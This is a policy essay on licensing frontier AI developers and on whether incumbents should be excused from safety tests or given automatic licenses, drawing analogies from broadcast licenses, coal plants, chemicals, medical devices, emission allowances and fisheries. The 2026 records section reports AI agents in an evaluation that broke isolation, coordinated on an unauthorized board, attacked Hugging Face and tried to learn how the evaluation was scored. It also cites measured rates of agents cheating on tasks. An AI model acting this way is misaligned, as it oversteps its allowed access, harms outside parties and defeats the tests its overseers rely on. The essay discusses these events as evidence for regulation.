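The FCC gave three reasons for its policy in the Florida case, and the court accepted them. First, a challenger's plans are untested and may not match what the incumbent has already done. Second, a station that expects renewal will invest in good service. Third, if incumbents had to compete as though they were new applicants, the FCC might reshuffle the industry haphazardly.

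The second reason has limits, because the expectancy encourages stations to invest in good service only if poor service puts the license at risk, and the FCC had never shown that it did. Continuity is a stronger argument. Viewers rely on a newsroom that has covered their city for years, and a transfer can also damage businesses that depend on the station. The *Herald Traveler*, which had depended on its television profits, closed within months of losing Channel 5.

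On the other hand, the new owners of Channel 5 largely did what they had promised. They produced an unusual amount of local programming and built one of the most admired stations in the country. In 1982 they sold it to Metromedia, a national chain, for $220 million. The FCC had chosen them partly because they were local, but local ownership lasted only about a decade. One case is not enough to tell whether challengers usually keep their promises, and there are few others to examine because the FCC almost never let challengers win.

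### Whether a regulator can tell who is better

The best argument against reopening licenses is that comparative hearings were bad at picking winners. They were certainly slow. The Boston contest began in 1954 and the winner went on the air in 1972, and the Florida challenge took about twelve years. The hearings also invited lobbying, as the publisher's lunch showed.

In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), an applicant for a radio license in Delaware challenged the FCC's preference for owners who managed their own stations. The appeals court found that after 28 years the FCC had no evidence that the policy produced any of the benefits the agency claimed. Winners could sell the station after a year, so even a sincere promise to manage it might not last. The court struck down the preference, and the FCC suspended its comparative hearings. In 1997 Congress told the agency to auction new commercial licenses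 instead.

An AI regulator choosing among developers would face some of the same difficulties. An incumbent could show how it had handled a frontier model, including what incidents occurred and how quickly it reported them. An entrant that had never trained one could offer only a safety plan, so the FCC's first reason would favor the incumbent at least as much as it did in broadcasting. If the regulator gave credit for experienced staff or a large safety budget, it would repeat the FCC's mistake of rewarding a plausible sign of quality without checking whether it predicted performance.

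An AI regulator's task would be easier in other respects. The FCC could not say much about which programs were good without threatening free speech, and no test could measure whether a station served its city. An AI regulator could run the same dangerous-capability tests on two models, or have the same team try to breach two developers' security, and compare the results. It could also record the scores it gave to winning applicants and later check them against incidents, a kind of follow-up the FCC neglected for 28 years. This would show whether high scores predicted fewer incidents among the winners, though not how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

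These comparisons between broadcasting and AI are inferences, but the FCC's chairman from 2013 to 2017 has drawn a more sweeping lesson. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he writes that broadcast licensing shifted from protecting the public to protecting those lucky enough to hold a license. He expects the same of AI licenses for the largest developers and prefers enforceable standards for everyone, overseen by a new agency. He also notes that freely available models make AI less scarce than the airwaves, which is a good reason to doubt that a cap on AI licenses would be as effective as a cap on stations. The most advanced models, however, still need computing power that few companies can afford.

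His experience bears more on renewal than on licensing. The FCC's trouble began when it treated seniority as a tiebreaker and never defined when an incumbent's record would be too weak to justify renewal. An AI law could define that in advance, for example by denying any renewal expectancy to a developer that had hidden an incident or fallen below a published score. It would also need short license terms. Eight years is a long time for a television station to go without competition, and the most advanced AI model of 2018 would have little commercial use today.

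## Excusing incumbents from the safety test

When the FCC renewed a station's license without comparing the station with a challenger, it still had to consider whether the station had served the public. Automatic AI licensing could omit even that review and excuse incumbents from the safety test that every entrant must pass. The usual justification is that an incumbent has built frontier models for years and people have seen the results, so its record is a good enough substitute for the test. American law has excused existing power plants, chemicals and medical devices from rules that applied to new ones, so there are decades of evidence on how such exemptions work.

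### Coal plants that did not retire

The Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new power plants and left existing ones to the states. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and for old plants that undergo a major modification. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) explains that this effectively required large new coal boilers to install a scrubber, a device that removes sulfur dioxide from the exhaust. A scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost between $25 million and $150 million, and existing boilers could run without one.

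Lawmakers expected the exemption to fade away because coal plants were supposed to last about 30 years, but it gave owners a reason to keep them open. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005) models an owner who retires a machine at the age T when its maintenance cost C(T), which rises with age, equals the net revenue NR it earns. Stricter standards make new machines more expensive, so firms build fewer of them, which raises both the net revenue of each existing machine and the age at which its owner retires it.

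If old machines pollute more, a tougher standard for new ones can increase total pollution for a while. Stavins cites an estimate that the 1981 limits on car emissions raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1% over four years, because people kept their old cars longer. By 1990 emissions were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the limits.

Power plants last much longer than cars, so the delay was longer too. More than 40% of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still running in 2018, though some would have survived without the exemption. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) estimates the exemption's effect by comparing exempt boilers with regulated ones, taking account of each state's own sulfur rules. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%, and exempt boilers ran about 1,150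 more hours a year. These figures imply that 1.6% of exempt boilers retired each year instead of 4%. At those rates, 72% would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44% without the exemption.

The effect on pollution is less certain. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year, down from up to $65 billion in their 2022 draft. Another study that Stavins reviews found that regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Bushnell and Wolfram, in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that stricter enforcement made owners invest less in exempt plants but had no discernible effect on emissions.

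The exemption had a reasonable defense, which *Grandfathering Coal* (Revesz, Bumpers and colleagues, 2016) debates. William Bumpers, a lawyer who represents owners of coal plants, argues that fitting controls to every major polluter in 1970 would have been an economic disaster. It would also have been wasteful, since many uncontrolled plants do not push the surrounding air over federal limits. States could still order controls on any existing plant that did. Jack Lienke replies that states often failed to enforce those orders, and that when they sued, courts gave the plants later deadlines. Some plants built taller chimneys, which sent the pollution into the next state.

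Owners also had an incentive to widen the exemption. Routine maintenance did not count as a modification, so they disputed what was routine. In *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, Nash and Revesz (2007) describe how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent three decades defining routine maintenance before the Bush administration changed the definition in the owners' favor, starting in 2002. They conclude that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify such exemptions.

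The most successful reform made the exemption matter less. In 1990 Congress capped sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and let the plants trade allowances, so old plants also had to pay for what they emitted. According to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a 1998 Senate bill to make old plants meet the rules for new ones within ten years failed. Many coal plants closed after 2005, but *The Roles of Energy Markets and Environmental Regulation* (Linn and McCormack, 2017) attributes nearly all of those retirements to gas prices and electricity demand.

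### Chemicals that stayed on the market untested

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify EPA 90 days before it starts making a new chemical so that EPA can review it. About 62,000 chemicals already in use when these reviews began in 1979 stayed on the market without review. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006) reported that EPA had since required tests on fewer than 200 of them and restricted only five. Over the same period, EPA's reviews led to action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals.

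The old chemicals were not necessarily safer. Before EPA could order a test, it had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people or the environment might be substantially exposed to it. Writing a testing rule took two to ten years. To restrict the chemical, EPA then had to prove that the risk was unreasonable. A lack of data therefore protected a chemical from regulation. EPA tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, a known carcinogen, in 1989, but a court threw out the rule two years later for lack of substantial evidence.

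New chemicals did not face much of a test either. Companies did not have to supply safety data, so EPA often had to predict toxicity from structurally similar molecules. But EPA could act on a new chemical before anyone depended on it. For an old one, it had to win a long legal argument while sales continued.

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA must now keep at least 20 evaluations of existing chemicals under way, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. According to Marrapese, Watson and Amick (2026), in *What the "New TSCA" Has Accomplished*, EPA has regulated ten existing chemicals since then, after issuing only one enforceable rule in the previous 40 years.

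This is an improvement, but it is slow. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* lists 22 evaluations that began in December 2019. By October 2026, EPA had finished 12 of them and published drafts of nine, and one had not got past its scope document. None had led to a proposed restriction. The law gives EPA seven years to go from choosing a chemical to restricting it. If EPA kept 20 evaluations going and finished each in three years, it would need 420 years to evaluate the roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies make or import in the largest volumes. Some of the finished rules are also unsettled. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update*, two were before a federal appeals court in mid-2026, and EPA planned to amend two others.

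### Medical devices cleared by resemblance

Congress also began requiring federal review of medical devices in 1976. It wanted the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to examine evidence that high-risk devices were safe and effective before approving them. The maker of a moderate-risk device could instead file a notice, called a 510(k) after its section of the law, showing that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the law passed. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA had requested, found that nobody had systematically assessed those older devices. Clearance therefore showed only that a new device was as safe as one of these unassessed devices.

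In 1990 Congress let makers compare a new device with one that had been cleared by comparison, which allowed long chains of comparisons. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 later meshes to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants, and FDA's public files contained no clinical data on any of them.

FDA also let more than 170 types of high-risk device use the 510(k) route as a temporary measure. According to FDA's *515 Program Initiative*, 26 of the agency's regulations on such devices still needed final action in 2009, about three decades later. In Cardiovascular Business' *IOM chair discusses 510(k) report*, the chair of the Institute of Medicine's committee said lawmakers had assumed that new devices would eventually replace the old ones. Congress had already made the same mistake with coal plants, assuming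 that new plants would replace old ones.

There is less evidence of harm from devices than from coal plants. The committee saw no public-health crisis and thought that long use gave at least some confidence in the older devices. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) covers 28,556 devices and reports that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route. But devices that had passed the full review were 2.7 times as likely to face a recall over time. The full review covers the riskiest devices, so this does not show that it is worse. The committee also found that data collected after sale were too poor to show how safe the devices were, so the record that was supposed to make a test unnecessary was not good enough to judge them by.

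The committee recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but it remains in use. FDA's *Strengthening the 510(k) Program* reports that the agency has moved to end the process's use for high-risk devices and has barred makers from citing more than 1,000 past clearances. In 2018 FDA was concerned that nearly 20% of applications relied on devices more than ten years old, according to Ropes & Gray's *A Step Forward* (2023), and it proposed publishing a list of devices cleared this way. Commenters objected that an older device may have the best long-term safety data, which is a fair point only for devices whose results someone had tracked. FDA instead issued advice on choosing a good comparison device.

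### Extra time under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives existing general-purpose models extra time to comply. Since August 2, 2025, developers that release a new model in the EU have had to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for systemic risks and report serious incidents. Models that were on the EU market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so it did not qualify for the extension. The European Commission could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026, so the practical advantage is closer to one year than two.

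In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone the act's rules for high-risk systems. The proposal left the 2027 date for older general-purpose models unchanged. It would also give older systems that must label the content they generate until February 2027 to comply.

Two years is short compared with the life of a coal plant, but it is long for an AI model. Most of the leading models of mid-2025 already have successors, so for many of them the extra time will amount to a full exemption. This does little harm if the successors have to comply at once, but the act leaves some doubt about whether they do. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a developer's later work on a pre-trained model as part of that model's life, so a company could claim the 2027 deadline for a much-improved version of an old model.

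The act is more generous to older high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems used by public authorities must comply by a final deadline. The design-change condition closely resembles New Source Review's modification test, and developers may respond as plant owners did, by avoiding improvements or arguing that they are minor.

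### When the weights are already public

Meta, DeepSeek and other companies have published the weights of some of their models. A company can stop offering a model through its own servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Those people can also retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. Excusing such a model from a safety test therefore releases nothing new, and the copies would remain even if the model failed. The government could still regulate companies that host the model, and it could refuse to license the developer's next one. It would also learn from the test how dangerous the model already in circulation is.

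Judging new models against a public one would be riskier. A developer could argue that its new model is no more dangerous than one that anyone can download. On similar reasoning, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Such reasoning is sensible for a single decision, since withholding one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available.

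The problem is repeated comparison, as with the surgical meshes. If a regulator accepts any model that is at most 10% more dangerous than the last one it accepted, the newest model could be 2.6 times as dangerous as the first after ten rounds. No AI bill in Congress is known to license models by comparison, but a law that did so would also need a fixed limit on danger.

### What incumbents' records looked like in 2026

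In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" and has since begun monitoring every reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, for its most capable models. California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

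The episode damages OpenAI's record but also weakens the case for relying on tests alone, because the agents went wrong during a test. A regulator would need to secure its own evaluations before running them on anyone's models.

A tracker launched in early December by the security company Gray Swan compares developers more directly, measuring how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A regulator that set the pass mark at 10% would approve one Google model and reject another. Cheating on a task is not the same as causing a disaster, and 25 scenarios are a small sample of what agents do. Even so, a regulator clearly needs to know more about a model than which company made it.

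A record can also be hard to interpret. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and more than 1,000 people had signed it by November 24. The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. When Anthropic made that change, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors continued. The two sides disagree about the company's strategy, which a test score cannot settle, and a regulator that accepted reputation in place of a test would have to take a side.

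None of this shows that entrants would behave better. Incumbents' failures are visible partly because they have run powerful models at scale, and an entrant may have a clean record only because it has not had the chance to fail. An incumbent's record is useful evidence, but the records of 2026 vary too much between companies and models to replace a test.

### Whether a deadline is enough

Defenders of an exemption can still say that the government could not test everyone on the first day. Suppose ten frontier models are on sale when a licensing law takes effect and the regulator can examine four a year. The last result would arrive after two and a half years. Withdrawing all ten in the meantime would hurt customers who depend on them and make incumbents less likely to consent to the law. Incumbents can also offer incident logs and past test results, which entrants lack. Some form of provisional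 license is therefore reasonable.

A temporary permission need not become permanent. Two years after the Clean Air Act, Congress passed the Clean Water Act, which did set standards for existing polluters, though weaker ones than for new polluters. But a deadline works only if missing it has consequences for the incumbent. American courts gave late power plants more time. The FDA's temporary route for high-risk devices had no firm end date. When the EPA misses its deadline for evaluating a chemical, the chemical stays on the market.

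Europe's 2007 chemicals regulation, REACH, made companies bear the consequences of delay. They had to register existing chemicals by 2010, 2013 or 2018, with the earliest date for those produced in the largest amounts. A company that missed its date lost the right to sell the chemical. By 2018 companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. Regulators later found that many of the files were incomplete, so the data came in faster than officials could check it, but the deadlines did get companies to submit it.

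An AI law could do the same. Each incumbent would have to submit its existing models for testing by a fixed date or lose permission to offer them, and the regulator would examine the most capable models first. If a company filed on time and the regulator fell behind, the company could keep operating for a limited extra period. The deadline should apply only to models already released when the law passed. Incumbents often release new models within months, and each new model should have to pass the entrants' test before release. Otherwise, a company could use the temporary exemption for one new model after another.

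## The argument that automatic licenses bring stability

A government can test incumbents as strictly as entrants and still give them first claim on a limited number of licenses. The best reason for doing so is that incumbents could wreck the licensing regime by refusing to take part in it. Nobody seems to have made this case in full for AI, but a defender would need four claims:

1. A licensing regime fails if actors able to break it stay outside.
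2. Those actors will join only if they expect to do better inside.
3. An automatic license makes sure that they do better inside.
4. No cheaper inducement would bring them in.

### When an incumbent joins

Let V be what a license is worth to an incumbent. Let G be what the incumbent gains from a calmer race, such as a lower risk that a rival rushes out something dangerous. Let O be its outside option. If its license is automatic, it joins when

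V + G ≥ O

Under open competition it wins a license only with probability p, and preparing a bid costs it c whether or not it wins. It then joins when

pV + G − c ≥ O

Suppose the license is worth 100, the calmer race is worth 20, and the outside option is worth 70. The incumbent has a 40% chance of winning an open competition, and a bid costs 5.

| Rule | Value of joining | Outside option | Decision |
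|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic license | 100 + 20 = 120 | 70 | joins |
| Open competition | 40 + 20 − 5 = 55 | 70 | refuses |
| Open competition with stronger enforcement | 40 + 20 − 5 = 55 | 50 | joins |

Enforcement here means anything that makes refusal less attractive, such as cutting off a holdout's supply of chips or closing markets to its products. The government can win over the same incumbent either by guaranteeing it a license or by lowering its outside option. If the outside option is 55 or less, the guarantee is unnecessary. But generous licenses could not make up for a complete lack of enforcement, because a license is worth 100 only if the government can stop unlicensed developers from selling the same thing.

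An incumbent may refuse even an automatic license. Suppose inspections, security rules and limits on training cut the license's value from 100 to 45. Joining is then worth 65, and the incumbent refuses. The five nuclear-weapon states had an easier choice, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their weapons without accepting inspections. Incumbents are most likely to accept automatic licenses that come with few conditions, which is a problem for a regime whose purpose is safety.

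Automatic licenses are also an expensive way to buy stability. In the example, the incumbent gets 50 more than it needs. Open competition leaves it only 15 short, and the government could close that gap with a payment worth 15 or a rule change that raised the incumbent's chance of winning from 40% to 55%. In practice, a government does not know an incumbent's outside option, and the incumbent has good reason to exaggerate it. The wide margin of an automatic license protects against that uncertainty at the public's expense.

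Losing bidders are a bigger problem for open competition. An incumbent that has bid and lost keeps only the calmer race, worth 20, while its outside option is worth 50 even under the stronger enforcement, so it will leave if it can do so freely. Free exit also makes the competition more attractive at the start. With an outside option of 70, the incumbent has a 40% chance of ending up with 120 and a 60% chance of leaving with 70. That is worth 85 after the cost of the bid, so it enters. A treaty that awarded licenses by competition might therefore attract every leading state and then lose those whose bids failed. To keep them, the members would have to cut the outside option to 20, or keep it at 50 and pay each loser at least 30.

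### How much harm a holdout can do

A regime can survive without some of the actors able to break it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did despite its holdouts.

Whether AI licensing could work without every developer depends on which ones stay out. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, for a combined risk of about 18%. If eight of them join and licensing eliminates their risk, the total falls to about 4%, so an incomplete regime is well worth having. But if the two holdouts are the most advanced developers and each carries a risk of 8%, the same regime only cuts the total from 28% to 15%.

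Holdouts can also drive members out. The calmer race is worth 20 only if the main rivals are in it. If the leader stays outside and keeps racing, that gain may disappear for everyone. An open competition is then worth 35 to the incumbent in the example, so the incumbent would refuse even with the stronger enforcement. An incumbent with an automatic license would still stay, since the license alone is worth 100. This is the best support for the first claim, but it applies to a few leaders rather than to every company active on the cutoff date.

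### Free allowances for sulfur dioxide

The American cap on sulfur dioxide is a well-known case of the government giving a regulated industry valuable rights for free. Throughout the 1980s two powerful members of Congress blocked bills against acid rain. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the responsible House committee, feared tighter standards for cars. Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader for part of that time, came from West Virginia, which mined and burned high-sulfur coal. President Reagan also opposed environmental regulation.

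The 1990 law capped power plants' sulfur dioxide emissions at about 9 million tons a year from 2000 and gave existing and planned plants tradable allowances, each permitting one ton. The government held back 2.8% of the allowances for auctions but returned the proceeds to the plants. *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* (Joskow and Schmalensee, 1998) reports that people expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year. Schmalensee had helped prepare the administration's proposal and negotiate it with the Senate.

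If Congress had used the allowances to win over the law's opponents, we would expect the high-sulfur states to have received extra. Joskow and Schmalensee tested this by comparing each state's allowances for 2000 to 2009 with the average it would have received under three simpler formulas. West Virginia got 18% less than this benchmark and Pennsylvania 14% less, although both had been among the most aggressive opponents of acid rain laws. California, which burned little coal, got three times its benchmark. States with clean plants had argued successfully that the law should not penalize them for already being clean.

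The coal states got some help. Utilities that installed scrubbers before 2000 received bonus allowances, which helped them keep burning local coal, and Ohio, Indiana and Illinois did fairly well in those early years. But Byrd's amendment to give generous aid to miners who lost their jobs failed by one vote.

The opponents, then, gave in because they had lost the power to refuse, not because they received free allowances. George Bush had promised to be "the Environmental President", and George Mitchell of Maine, who strongly supported acid rain controls, had replaced Byrd as majority leader. In terms of the joining condition, the coal states' outside option had become much worse, so Congress no longer had to offer them much for their consent. The allowances did help build a broad majority. No member forced a vote on how to divide them, and when Joskow and Schmalensee simulated such votes,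 the actual division won against the plausible alternatives.

Dividing the allowances was also messy. Because Congress had fixed the total, every extra allowance for one state came out of the others' shares, and the rules for the years after 2000 grew to about 30 provisions. The list for the earlier years even included two generating units in Wisconsin that had retired in 1988. Lawmakers who gave away AI licenses would probably face the same lobbying over who counts as an incumbent. They could, however, follow Congress in keeping the power to cancel allowances without compensation, which let it win support without giving away permanent property.

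### Free quotas for fishers

Many countries limit overfishing by setting a total catch and dividing it into tradable quotas. Governments nearly always give the quotas to existing fishers according to their past catch. Anderson, Arnason and Libecap (2010), in *Efficiency Advantages of Grandfathering in Rights-Based Fisheries Management*, knew of only four cases in which a government had relied mainly on auctions, and two of those governments, Russia and Estonia, had since abandoned theirs.

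Giving fishers free quotas has not consistently won their consent. Anderson and colleagues themselves call disagreement over allocation one of the main obstacles to quota systems, which by 2005 covered perhaps 20% of the world's catch. According to *A New Approach to Managing Fisheries*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, operators in the same fishery may be strongly for or against quotas. In 1996 the US Senate, responding to complaints from some fishing states, used a new fisheries law to impose a moratorium on further quota systems. Free quotas win over fishers who receive large ones, but those with small past catches have much less reason to agree that past catch should be the measure.

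Anderson and colleagues' main argument for free quotas is that they encourage investment. In a competitive auction, the winning company pays roughly what the right is worth, which leaves it with less wealth. Lenders then see a greater risk of default and charge more interest, and the company spends less on research and better methods. Over time the whole fishery earns less than it could have. They point to New Zealand, where abalone quotas rose from about NZ$33,000 a ton in 1988 to NZ$320,000 in 1993. Some of that increase came from closing the fishery to newcomers, and some from new boats, research and marketing.

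They acknowledge that they cannot test the theory directly because they lack comparable fisheries with different allocation methods. The theory also fits small, specialized companies best, and most of Iceland's fishing companies had only one boat. Among AI developers, an upfront payment would hurt a start-up far more than Google or Meta, which can fund research from other businesses. The theory is therefore at least as good a reason to spare entrants an auction as to give incumbents free licenses.

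One of their examples suggests a cheaper inducement than a license. From 2002 to 2004, holders of between 77 and 87 of the 100 permits in an Alaskan salmon fishery joined a cooperative that pooled its profits. Members used only about a quarter of their permits, while nearly all the nonmembers fished, and members whose permits stayed idle still shared in the gains. A licensing regime could similarly pay unsuccessful developers a share of license fees, which might keep some of them in the regime, though the cooperative did not attract every permit holder.

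### Money already spent

Incumbents can also argue that they deserve licenses because they invested billions of dollars when the law allowed anyone to build frontier AI. This argument concerns fairness and efficiency, so it does not depend on whether they could undermine the licensing regime.

The legal economist Louis Kaplow has been the most influential critic of this argument. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) argues that the risk of a new law resembles the risk of a new competitor or a change in fashion. Governments normally leave investors to bear such risks, because investors who bear them make better decisions. *Transition Policy* (Kaplow 2003) gives the example that people build too much on flood plains if the government compensates everyone whose building floods. Similarly, a developer that expects a government to protect its investment has less reason to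 ask whether the government might soon restrict the technology.

Kaplow adds that arguments from reliance are circular. What investors can reasonably expect depends on whether governments usually protect past investments, so their expectations cannot settle which policy is right. AI investors also had some warning, since senators were proposing licenses in 2023 and OpenAI supported the idea.

Kaplow insists that the government should treat gains and losses from a new law alike, which damages the case for automatic licenses even more. If the government should compensate companies for their losses, it should also tax their windfalls. A cap on licenses gives a windfall to everyone who gets one, so an incumbent that asks for a free license is asking the government to protect it from the costs of the law and let it keep the profits.

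The best reply to Kaplow is Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008), which considers a factory that has already installed a scrubber when a better one becomes available. Suppose the old scrubber prevents $80 million of damage, and the new one would prevent $100 million and cost $30 million. A new factory should buy the new scrubber. The existing factory would spend $30 million to prevent only another $20 million of damage, so the law should let it keep the old one.

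Shavell limits this argument to durable precautions. If a precaution is a continuing effort, such as inspecting a tank for leaks, an existing factory is in the same position as a new one and should meet the new rule at once. The argument also applies only to rules that set a standard. If a company must instead pay for all the harm it causes, it will make the right choice about upgrading on its own.

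For AI, Shavell's reasoning might justify letting an incumbent keep a secure data center that meets last year's specifications. It would not excuse the incumbent from monitoring its models or testing new ones, because it has to do that work again each time. It also does not justify an exclusive right to build frontier AI, because which precautions a developer should take is a separate question from who may develop.

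Kaplow accepts that governments sometimes behave badly, and that a government may lose investors' trust if it seizes investments without warning. He notes that compensation can make a reform easier to pass by buying off its opponents. Those are better reasons than fairness for treating incumbents gently. But a company refused a license could still sell its chips or rent them to a license holder, so refusal would cost it much less than confiscation.

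### Whether being first creates a claim

Philosophers have debated whether earlier users of a resource deserve more of it, mostly in debates about greenhouse gases. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, argues that they deserve some additional share. He starts from John Locke's theory that people who work unowned land may keep it if they leave "enough and as good" for others and take no more than they can use. When further claims would start to harm others, the community stops accepting new ones, and those who arrived earlier keep their plots.

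Bovens applies this to the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. The first countries to industrialize used some of that capacity when there was plenty for everyone, so negotiators should give some weight to what those countries built then. Emissions after that limit was passed create no such claim, even if nobody knew it at the time.

Bovens does not think past use alone should determine who gets emission rights. He compares emissions to a lake crowded with pleasure boats, where it seems fair to license the existing owners and make newcomers wait. But a country without emission rights is much worse off than a person without a boat, because it may stay poor. He also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a man who owns the only desert well that has not run dry. The owner has a weak claim to charge whatever he likes if he was merely lucky, and a stronger one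 if the others failed to look after their wells. Bovens concludes that unequal emission rights should gradually become more equal.

Critics find even this too generous. *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics* (Kamminga 2020) summarizes the main objections. Simon Caney argues that rights based on past emissions would trap poor countries in poverty and reward those who caused the problem. Carl Knight objects that releasing carbon does not seem like an act that earns anyone a right to release more. *A Luck-Based Moral Defense of Grandfathering* (Schuessler 2017) rejects the argument from Locke but argues that countries already dependent on fossil fuels when they learned of the danger were unlucky and deserve time to adjust.

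None of these philosophers was writing about AI. The closest thing to a commons in AI is the amount of risk the public will accept. If a government caps the number of developers because today's number is already too dangerous, then on Bovens's reasoning some incumbents started after the limit had been passed, and their recent work gives them no claim to a license. The boat comparison helps incumbent companies a little, because a company turned away in favor of an earlier one can do something other than build frontier AI, which limits the harm to it. But an excluded country could lose much of a major industry, which is closer to the case of emissions.

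Kamminga defends grandfathering by arguing that fossil fuels became useful resources only through the culture and inventions of particular societies, which therefore have a claim to use them. This argument fits AI better than Bovens's does, because developers built their models rather than found them. But although creating a model gives its developer a claim to that model, it is a much weaker reason to stop someone else from creating a better one.

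### The rush to qualify

Companies that expect a future license to depend on their past activity have a reason to do more of that activity now. According to *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, an economic study of resources such as fish, water and carbon, the prospect of a future market affects welfare before the market exists, and the outcome is worst when firms expect rights based on past use. The expectation of limits meant to protect a resource therefore speeds up its use.

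A company may have reason to join the rush even if it is unsure what the rule will be. Suppose a license will be worth 100, and a large training run would lose 20 before counting the license but would qualify the company for one. The run is worthwhile if the company sees more than a one-in-five chance that lawmakers will adopt a rule that grants licenses for such runs. Serious public debate about licensing could raise the odds that much well before anyone drafts a bill.

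A cutoff date in the past, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, prevents a rush only if companies did not expect it. Kaplow makes the general point that if a government keeps doing one thing while promising another, people eventually expect what it does. So a company that knows how governments have treated the first users of runways, airwaves and fisheries could reasonably guess that they will treat AI the same way, and start building up its record.

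Lawmakers could make the rush less harmful by choosing a qualifying act they want to encourage, such as passing an outside security audit. Companies rushing to qualify would then at least be improving their security. But more companies might qualify than the cap allows, and the government would again have to choose among them.

### Companies, states and the actors left out

The stability argument applies much better to states than to companies, which have poor alternatives to complying with a national law. If a company's best alternative is worth 10 to it, it complies even after losing an open competition, because the calmer race is still worth 20. It has more power earlier, when it can lobby against the bill. Electric utilities were in the same position in 1990. They could not opt out of the sulfur cap once it was law, so the consent that mattered was that of Congress. A legislature might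 still offer companies automatic licenses to get a bill passed, but it should treat them as a political concession, not as something the law needs in order to work.

Outside options vary more among states. Cutting off chips could worsen them for most countries, but not for the United States, which controls much of the supply. It would also affect China less than a smaller country, since China has its own chip industry and AI developers. The case for automatic status is therefore strongest for these two states and weakens quickly for states with worse outside options.

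A closed list may also become less stable over time, because the actors it excludes keep advancing. An excluded state gets only the calmer race, worth 20. Suppose its outside option is worth 15 this year, because it is far behind, and doubles every year as it catches up. It stays in the regime this year and leaves next year, when its outside option reaches 30. In an open competition with a 20% chance of a license, membership would be worth 35, which would keep it in for another year. After that, it would need a 45% chance of winning. An open competition can give the state a better chance in each round as it catches up, while a closed list gives it no chance of a license however strong it becomes. India made a similar calculation about nuclear weapons.

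### Proposals that build on the leaders

Several writers on AI would begin with the leading countries. Haydn Belfield's plan to withhold chips from badly regulated states affects the joining condition by making it worse for them to stay out. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* adds a reward, but it would share benefits mainly with countries that are behind, whereas an automatic license rewards those already ahead.

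Aaron Scher and colleagues rely on American and Chinese power to hold their coalition together but offer neither country an exclusive license in return. A calmer race alone must then be worth more to each country than staying out of the coalition, so both governments would have to fear the race enough to give up their lead.

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a voluntary version of the idea for companies. OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building advanced AI before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. This would concentrate work in whichever project led at the time, which could be a new entrant. An automatic license would instead favor whichever developers led on the cutoff date, even if a safer developer had since overtaken them.

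## The argument that automatic licenses entrench the first movers

A developer that overtakes the leaders after the cutoff date gets no automatic license, however safe it is. Starting from this point, opponents argue that automatic licenses keep out entrants that could do the work as well as the incumbents or better, and that the protection outlasts the reason for it. They also argue that protected companies gain power over their regulators, and that the public ends up worse off, whether through higher prices, slower innovation, weaker safety or the political influence of a few companies.

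Any cap excludes someone, so critics have to show that a fixed list does more harm than the cap alone would. The American airline industry provides something close to a natural experiment. For forty years, one federal agency kept new airlines off the main interstate routes, while a few airlines that flew only within one state used similar planes and did not need the agency's permission.

### The airlines that were flying in 1938

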